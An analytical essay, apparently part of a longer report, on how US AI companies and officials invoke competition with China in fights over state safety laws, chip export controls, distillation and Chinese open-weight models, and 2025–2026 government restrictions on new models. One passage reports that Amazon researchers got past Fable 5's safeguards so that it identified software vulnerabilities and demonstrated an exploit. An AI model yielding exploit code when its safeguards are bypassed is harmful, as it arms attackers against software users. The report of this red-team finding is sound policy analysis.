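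In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited money to influence elections). It raised over $100 million to support pro-industry candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". One early target was Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill. The fund's leaders said that such laws would "open the door for China to win the global race", according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

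### The companies' best case

The complaint about state laws is partly valid even if competition with China is set aside. A company offers the same model to customers all over the country, so it must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or maintain different versions. Some legal costs are fixed, which burdens small firms more. Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that SB 1047 would have required outside audits when the industry had no agreed auditing standards. Company officers would have had to describe a model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the lists useless.

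Fixed thresholds can also catch more companies as the technology advances. The firm noted that at least three models exceeded one of the bill's thresholds for computing power, up from none sixteen months earlier, and that the computing power used for training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer using a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months. The firm argued less convincingly that startups routinely exceeded the bill's other threshold, a training cost of $100 million. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on training one model.

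Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. This seems right, especially for open-weight models, which people can keep using after download without any contact with the developer. A strict state law could therefore handicap a lab in San Francisco while Californians kept using a model from Hangzhou.

Many executives probably also mean what they say about China. Amodei has warned that China could surpass America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. His support for mandatory testing makes it harder to dismiss his fear of China as an excuse to avoid rules. Marc Andreessen, whose firm fought SB 1047, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He may be just as sincere, although the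 claim also supports policies that would help his investments.

The objection to fifty sets of state rules is a reason to have a single set rather than no rules at all. A federal law with the same safety requirements would solve the problem of differing state laws. A company that also opposed that law would need to show that the requirements themselves would make America lose its lead.

### Would the rules have cost America its lead?

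In the worked example of delay, a firm that cites China is claiming that q, the chance of losing the lead, is high. Whether it is high depends on how long a rule would delay a lab and what the lab could do in the meantime. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, or about 30 weeks.

Suppose safety testing delays the release of each finished model by two weeks. If the lab works on its next model during the tests, its lead on the market falls from 30 weeks to 28 and stays there. If it has to stop all research during the tests and releases four models a year, it loses eight weeks each year, and the lead is gone in under four years. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a rule that delays a release threatens the lead much less than one that delays research.

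The ban in California's SB 1047 applied to releasing models. Andreessen Horowitz fairly objected that the bill's other duties covered developers who never sold a model, but paperwork and audits don't usually stop a training run. The fines would have been 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. More seriously, the state's attorney general could have sought the shutdown or deletion of a model, so the bill could have slowed a lab that broke the rules. Most of its other burdens would have been financial, and a few million dollars is a small part of what a frontier lab spends.

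A ban on release matters even less if takeoff is fast, because the lead that counts is then the one inside the lab, where the newest model helps build its successor whether or not customers can use it. Labs that expect AI to automate AI research should therefore worry less about delayed releases, and more about rules on training or internal use, than companies that expect ordinary progress and mainly want market share.

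### China's own rules

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, complained that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". China did regulate its AI companies. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required a security assessment and algorithm registration for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence opinion. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) describes tight controls on AI in finance, transport and public services. Rendall and colleagues cite a December 2025 article in *Nature* on China's plan to lead the world on AI regulation.

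Some of China's AI rules have clearly burdened companies. When China brought in rules for humanlike AI services in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026). Regulation therefore constrains Chinese firms as well as American ones.

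However, the fact that China has rules doesn't prove that American ones would be harmless. The 2023 measures exempt research that a company hasn't turned into a public service, and their emphasis on public opinion is more about political control than preventing biological attacks. A Chinese lab could face strict rules on its chatbot's public output and fairly light ones on what it trains. Judging whether an American safety law would put American labs at a disadvantage requires comparing the two countries' rules on the same activity, which the companies' slogans about China don't do.

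American talk of a race may also affect how much China regulates. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's view, but it suggests that talk of a race works against regulation in both countries.

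### Did the argument change anything?

Lobbyists think the argument works. Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their minds when he brings up China, and start saying that "we need to beat the Chinese", according to Responsible Statecraft. Hashim told the same publication that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". Neither is neutral, since Andreessen was describing his own persuasiveness and Hashim co-wrote the study of how companies use the argument. Policymakers may also agree with a wealthy investor in conversation without changing how they vote.

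The lobbyists' most obvious success is the defeat of SB 1047, which California's legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The industry had also made many ordinary economic arguments, and the senior Democrat on the House science committee had written to Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, which was an unusual intervention in state politics (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). With so many influences on the outcome, the public record can't show whether the bill would have survived if nobody had mentioned China.

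New York's RAISE Act became law despite similar warnings and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The China argument therefore does not always stop a safety law, even when backed by a fund of over $100 million.

In at least one case, the argument about China came after the decision. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's executive order, and he did so on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right. R1 gave the administration a better justification for the decision and may also have made it harder to reverse, since anyone who later proposed restoring the rules would have to answer the question about China.

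## How companies cite China in disputes over chips and Chinese models

Most companies that cite China to oppose regulation want fewer rules, but companies that cite it in arguments about trade want opposite things. Anthropic says America will stay ahead by keeping its best chips away from Chinese labs, while Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, says America will stay ahead by selling them. They are arguing over export controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022.

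### Where the chip controls came from

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body with many members from the technology industry. In 2021 the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", according to Transformer. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

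WIRED traced the work on the October 2022 controls to several people who had overlapped at the White House's science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy helped fund. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, later advised the White House on technology.

Company influence explains some of the commission's requests better than others. Research money and Pentagon contracts would help American technology companies, but export controls cost chipmakers and toolmakers sales. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger ones. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower connections kept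 it within the limits. Washington closed that loophole in 2023, which it is unlikely to have done if Nvidia, the country's biggest chip company, were setting its chip policy.

The frontier labs had more to gain from the controls, but Transformer cites no lab that asked for the 2022 rules before they came out. OpenAI had released GPT-3 only two years earlier, and Anthropic was even newer. So the controls look mostly like the government's own strategy, drawing more on ideas from researchers and foundations than from companies. It's hard to say how much those researchers mattered, since an administration that already wanted to contain China might have hired them because they agreed with it.

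### Why the case for chip controls depends on timing

Suppose, with made-up dates, that export controls hold Chinese labs back immediately but also lead China's chip industry to catch up with America's in 12 years instead of 15. If AGI arrives in year 3, the controls have helped America, because Chinese labs are still held back. If it arrives in year 13, the controls have backfired, because China has good chips of its own, whereas without the controls it would still be buying Nvidia's.

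In early 2025 ChinaTalk asked Amodei about Nvidia's argument that the fewer chips America sells to China, the more customers Huawei will have. He replied that over 10 to 15 years this was "probably correct" and China would probably catch up. But he expected the critical period to come in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030, which made anything 10 to 15 years away "almost irrelevant". He could therefore accept Nvidia's argument about Huawei and still disagree with the company about what to sell to China.

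Sacks has made Nvidia's case from inside the White House, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. The argument makes sense if the contest will last for decades and the winner is the country whose technology everyone uses. It also requires China to be willing to buy the chips, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it wants independence whatever Washington does. Chinese companies are keener on American technology than their government is, and many of the large ones still depend on Nvidia's software for training.

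Amodei's 2024 proposal for an alliance of democracies, which he called an "entente" and credited to a draft from RAND, relies even more on fast progress. Once ahead, the allies would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that didn't would face a military with far better AI. The offer depends on a very large lead. If AI improved slowly, Beijing could refuse and spend the next decade catching up.

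Amodei also presents chip controls as a way to make AI safer. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said if America was two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. In the worked example of delay, chip controls would lower q, the chance that slowing down loses the lead. He called the argument that China would "jump ahead" if American companies slowed down "absolutely correct", and he saw export controls as the best way around it.

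A lead over China doesn't protect Anthropic from OpenAI, however. If Anthropic alone spent six months on safety, its American competitors could overtake it in that time. Amodei answered that a single law could bind all the American companies, which isn't possible between the United States and China. But Washington had passed no such law when he gave the interview, and without one the labs could use up the extra lead by racing each other.

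He also assumed that the two governments would "race to build it as fast as they can" by default. China's published plans don't show a race to AGI, and if they reflect what Beijing wants, the controls have less to prevent. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. Public plans can't rule that out. A secret programme would need many chips, which is a reason for controls even if you doubt that one exists.

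Anthropic repeated its case in a post on 14 May 2026, the week of Trump's summit in China. To strengthen American leadership in AI, it asked for stricter export controls and better protection against intellectual property theft by the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. That week, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a global system for governing AI that might include China, a softer line than in his 2025 submission to the White House.

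People who expect slow progress can still support chip controls, because ordinary AI also has military uses. Expecting AGI soon makes the case for controls much stronger.

### What each company stands to gain

Every company's position in these disputes also suits its business. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reviewed several companies' interests and concluded that some of their concern was probably genuine but all of them had money at stake. The table also covers Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

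| Company | What it has asked for | How it would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip sales to China and no early limits on open-weight models | More customers, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips |
| Anthropic | No powerful chips for China and a crackdown on distillation | Weaker and more expensive competitors |
| OpenAI | Action on distillation, but no early limits on open-weight models | Less price pressure, and less government control over what it can release |
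| Microsoft and Google | No early limits on open-weight models | Both sell access to such models through their cloud services |
| Replit | Continued access to Chinese models | Cheaper models to build its products on |

Anthropic gives up almost no sales by opposing chip exports to China, because neither it nor OpenAI offers its models there (Fortune, 2026). Individuals' positions on China can also fit their financial interests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought a lead of months could be decisive, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

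This means we can infer little from a company's position on chips about how sincerely it fears China. It doesn't prove that anyone is lying, since people often start or join businesses because of what they already believe.

### Chip policy from 2025 to December 2026

At first the Trump administration moved toward Nvidia's position. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). That rule had limited, among other things, Chinese companies' access to American chips through third countries. Later in 2025 the administration moved to loosen the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, covered Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. Officials would now consider each application to export these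 chips to China separately instead of presuming that they would refuse it.

Nvidia gained little from this. Beijing restricted the imports, and by November the company had lost access to China's domestic chip market, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

Chinese labs could still use Nvidia chips outside China. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, anywhere in the world. But the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Chinese labs could also rent time on chips that other companies owned in places such as Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026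 and a third by the end of 2027.

In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. The White House held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Then on 16 November the bureau announced a rule on renting computing power, which took effect three days later. It requires a licence for computing services that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies above roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report. It also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.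 Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, expected that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the gap between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more.

This is close to what Amodei wanted. In early 2025 he worried less about rented chips than exported ones, because an American provider can cut off a customer instantly, but he said renting needed to stop, at least on a large scale. By July 2026 he was asking for a crackdown on "workarounds".

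Officials had their own reasons to act, though. They suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rule came out four days later, and the scandal may explain that timing. It probably doesn't explain the policy, because the rule runs to 132 pages, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), and officials had presumably been writing it for much longer.

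Huang was back in his job by 23 November. Trump had publicly backed his return, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*, and senior officials had assured Nvidia's board that he posed no security risk. Despite this support, the rule stayed in force, and on 1 December the bureau issued guidance on complying with it.

The argument over timing may get a partial test in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its next main model on Huawei chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that the year would be critical for determining whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, Nvidia's warning about Huawei will have come true much sooner than Amodei expected.

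### Kimi K3 and the distillation accusations

The dispute over Chinese models began with accusations of copying. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee alleging that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it, according to Techdirt. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

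Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Techdirt found the accusation hard to believe because Fable 5 had been out only a short time and had been unavailable for part of it. This is a decent reason to doubt that Fable 5 contributed much to K3, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models.

In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI reported that it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies stood to gain from a crackdown, and outsiders can't easily check their records.

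Better evidence came from China in November, when a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed the lab's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Another source said that similar safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Both sources were anonymous, but they had no obvious interest in confirming what Anthropic had said. If they are right, the labs were distilling American models and found it useful. How much distillation contributed to K3's quality is unknown.

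People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his office saw Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Techdirt called this nonsense, comparing distillation to learning from other people's work, and pointed out that Anthropic had paid a large settlement to authors after building a library of pirated books. The comparison is partly fair, but it leaves out the terms of service, which forbid customers to distill a model.

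### The fight over Chinese open-weight models

Officials had wanted to limit Chinese models before K3 appeared. In 2025 the Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List and circulated draft rules to use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which relays Axios. The administration dropped these plans because some officials thought too much regulation would slow innovation. By July 2026 Sriram Krishnan and others who favoured light regulation had left, and officials focused on national security had gained influence.

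OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Late that July, the New York Times reported that both were also lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which relays the Times report, notes that both companies faced price pressure from cheaper Chinese models. It adds that K3 was still well behind the best Western models on cybersecurity tests, which weakens the security case for banning it immediately.

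Opponents of a ban on Chinese open-weight models organised quickly. Nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). On 24 July, Huang used his first post on X to promote Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

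The signatories acknowledged that nobody can recall an open model once its weights are public. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally good models, and that more people can find faults in a model they can inspect. They called distillation a common and legitimate technique, but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" needed a targeted response. They didn't name China, although Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models.

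Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had signed a letter against restrictions while, if the Times was right, lobbying for them in private. It may have wanted limits on Chinese models but feared any precedent for the government deciding which models a company could offer. The US government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market the month before.

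Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July Amodei replied to critics who thought the company wanted a ban to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop terrorists or hackers. He admitted that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that open models help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

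This is hard to reconcile with the Times report unless the lobbying was for something short of a ban, such as sanctions over distillation. Amodei had already taken this public position in early 2025, when he said that open models were fine up to a certain scale and that the strength of DeepSeek's model mattered, not whether people could download it.

Techdirt asked why distillation was on Amodei's list at all, since safety tests would catch a dangerous model however it was trained. It argued that a crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. But those tests address only one of Amodei's two fears, that criminals and terrorists would misuse AI. He was even more worried that an authoritarian government would overtake America, and he thought distillation could bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the frontier. The crackdown has a purpose if you share that fear,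 but it would also protect Anthropic's prices, so we can't tell from the policy which reason mattered more to the company.

After the industry's outcry, the administration backed off and decided to concentrate on making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays a later Times report. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had been debating options with Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power.

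Besides the outcry, relations with Beijing may also have influenced the decision. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and people in the industry didn't expect tough measures before then. The White House had already spared DeepSeek in June for the sake of those relations. The decision wasn't final, and in November a source at a leading Chinese lab told Nikkei Asia that developers there still feared an American ban.

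### What a divided industry can get from Washington

If the labs steered American policy on China, decisions should have gone their way fairly consistently. They didn't.

| Date | What Washington did | Whose position it matched |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips to China | Anthropic's later position |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider H200 exports case by case | Nvidia's |
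| June 2026 | Held off blacklisting DeepSeek and others | Neither clearly, as the reported motive was diplomatic |
| Summer 2026 | Shelved curbs on Chinese open-weight models | Nvidia's |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese labs' use of chips overseas | Anthropic's |

Anthropic and Nvidia each won some policy disputes and lost others, and the reversals tracked changes of officials at least as closely as they tracked lobbying. Chip policy loosened after Trump's advisers replaced Biden's. Plans to restrict Chinese models returned after Krishnan left and the security officials gained influence. When the industry is divided, officials can usually cite a large company that supports what they already want to do.

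The companies that got their way in the summer of 2026 were also mostly chipmakers, cloud providers, investors and the hundreds of smaller firms that wanted cheap models, not frontier labs racing to build AGI behind closed doors. OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs that talk most about a fast takeoff, reportedly wanted the restrictions and didn't get them. So the episode is some evidence that the technology industry as a whole can stop a policy it dislikes, but it is rather weak evidence that the labs can get a policy they want.

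The labs can lose policy disputes in Washington and still drive the race. Decisions about chips and Chinese models mainly affect how far Chinese labs trail, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing with each other regardless. Disagreement over methods can also obscure a shared goal of keeping America ahead. Amodei wanted chip controls for that purpose. The signatories of Nvidia's letter, who were resisting restrictions, wrote that "America wins the AI era" by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and farms. An official who listened to both would hear two incompatible plans for winning, with neither side suggesting that losing was acceptable.

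## What happened in 2026 when Washington and the labs disagreed

Restrictions on chips and Chinese models leave American labs free to build and sell what they like. In 2026 the Trump administration also had to decide how to treat the labs' own models, and it clashed with the labs repeatedly between May and September. Someone had to give way each time, so these disputes are better evidence of who decides than most speeches.

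### A signing called off

Technology executives were due at the White House on 21 May to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. The draft included a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

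Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had all spoken with Trump since the night before, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March. Semafor credits the three with persuading the White House to drop the signing, though PYMNTS notes that Musk publicly disputed having pressed for this. Much of the information about the lobbying comes from anonymous sources. One of them told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the three were urging Trump to do what he already wanted to do, and China was a presentable reason for it.

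The industry was divided over the order, which OpenAI supported, according to Semafor. The opponents prevailed only until 2 June, when Trump signed a nearly identical text, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main change cut the government's early access to a model from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

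America's lead over China can't have changed much in twelve days. The China argument could still justify the shorter review, because sixty days is more than a quarter of the seven-month lead Epoch AI measured. But it couldn't justify dropping the order, since the scheme was voluntary and a lab could keep training its next model during the review.

The signed order also disclaimed any power to require licences or advance approval for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, but ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two models.

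### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was available to the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then bypassed some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

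Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). They sent him to Bessent, the treasury secretary. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The company objected, and early that evening Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them, even one living in America or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

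Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought this risk had some factual basis but knew of no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners worldwide. The Commerce Department had also told companies for years that using software remotely didn't count as an export.

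Amazon's report prompted the order but probably wasn't its only cause. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and had ended that company's access when asked. Anthropic was also still fighting the Pentagon over being labeled a supply chain risk.

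It's hard to tell how dangerous the Amazon technique was, because nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion. The government had not published the order or its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case.

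On 26 June Lutnick let trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to major new models, staff to help with testing and a significant share of computing power, which was rather more help than the voluntary order had asked for. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

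The order also barred some of Anthropic's own staff from its best models for two weeks, which could have slowed research as well as sales. As many as 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), although some of them are American citizens. Officials probably didn't intend to bar employees, since they exempted them from the Mythos 5 controls before lifting the rest. No public evidence shows how much work the lab lost.

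### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

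OpenAI complied on 26 June. Around 20 companies got access, and Altman told his staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would vet each customer. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The wider release followed on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" by then and praised the government's technical ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

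OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. It had been showing officials the model for about a month, so it may well have accepted some limit even without Anthropic's example. But few companies would refuse a request from a government that had just taken a rival's best product off the market. An adviser to several labs said companies were "walking on eggshells", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico. The companies feared that lobbying too hard for clear rules could lead the government to impose export controls on them.

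That fear gave the government power even where its legal position was weak. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers sued, but Anthropic negotiated, which makes sense because a court victory might have come long after its newest model was obsolete.

Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, warned in June that the administration was imposing "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". His warning was too pessimistic, since both companies had made their models generally available by 9 July. The damage to foreign customers' trust may last longer. Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the Anthropic order and advertised it as free of borders.

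### Did the labs invite the controls?

Some critics think Anthropic brought government intervention on itself. An administration official told Politico that a company can't tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay out of it. Jon Decker, who runs a group opposed to heavy regulation, quotes this remark in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026). He argues that Anthropic had begged for intervention to hurt its competitors, and that the whole industry suffered as a result. He also finds it ironic that a company that lobbied for export controls on Nvidia's chips became subject to export controls itself.

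Anthropic had said for months that its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public. An official who believed that and then heard that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards had good reason to be alarmed. Days before the government blocked Anthropic's release, Amodei had also argued that it should have the power to block unsafe releases.

But Anthropic's warnings can't explain why OpenAI faced restrictions too. OpenAI had worked with officials for weeks and kept quiet in public about Anthropic's troubles, yet it still needed approval for each customer. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. A source familiar with the government's thinking even made the opposite complaint about Anthropic, accusing it of a "lack of seriousness" about the Amazon report.

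Anthropic answered that it had asked for something different. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A 90-minute deadline and a letter without details didn't meet that standard. This is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, though Anthropic could have expected officials to remember its support for blocking releases better than the conditions it attached.

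Khan blamed the lack of preparation instead. He argued that the administration had dismissed the risks, and so had hired no experts and had no process ready when a real alarm came. Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, called the government's concerns entirely legitimate but thought it was overreacting. Both men have a stake in the dispute, but the sequence of events supports Khan. The June order gave agencies until August to decide which models counted as dangerous, and the crisis came in the second week after the order.

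### Trump turns down a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei proposed that the industry pace its development so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports Trump's response to reporters the next day. He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen", and said America had to keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins".

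There was no obvious way to bypass Trump through Congress. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident.

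The government in the worked example of delay also refused a joint slowdown, because it put the chance of a fast takeoff, p, at only 5%. Trump's words suggest a different calculation. If the dangers "won't happen", D is small, and if whoever wins AI wins everything, V is large. If D is 10 instead of 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the bracket δD − qV is 2 − 6 = −4. No value of p then makes the delay worthwhile, and a higher p makes it look worse. Convincing such a president that takeoff will be fast would only make him less willing to delay. The labs would have to convince him that a fast takeoff is dangerous, or that China wouldn't catch up during the delay.

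Amodei had partly conceded the second point. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. He and Trump therefore both thought losing the lead would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether America could risk giving up any of it for the sake of safety.

### The White House accord

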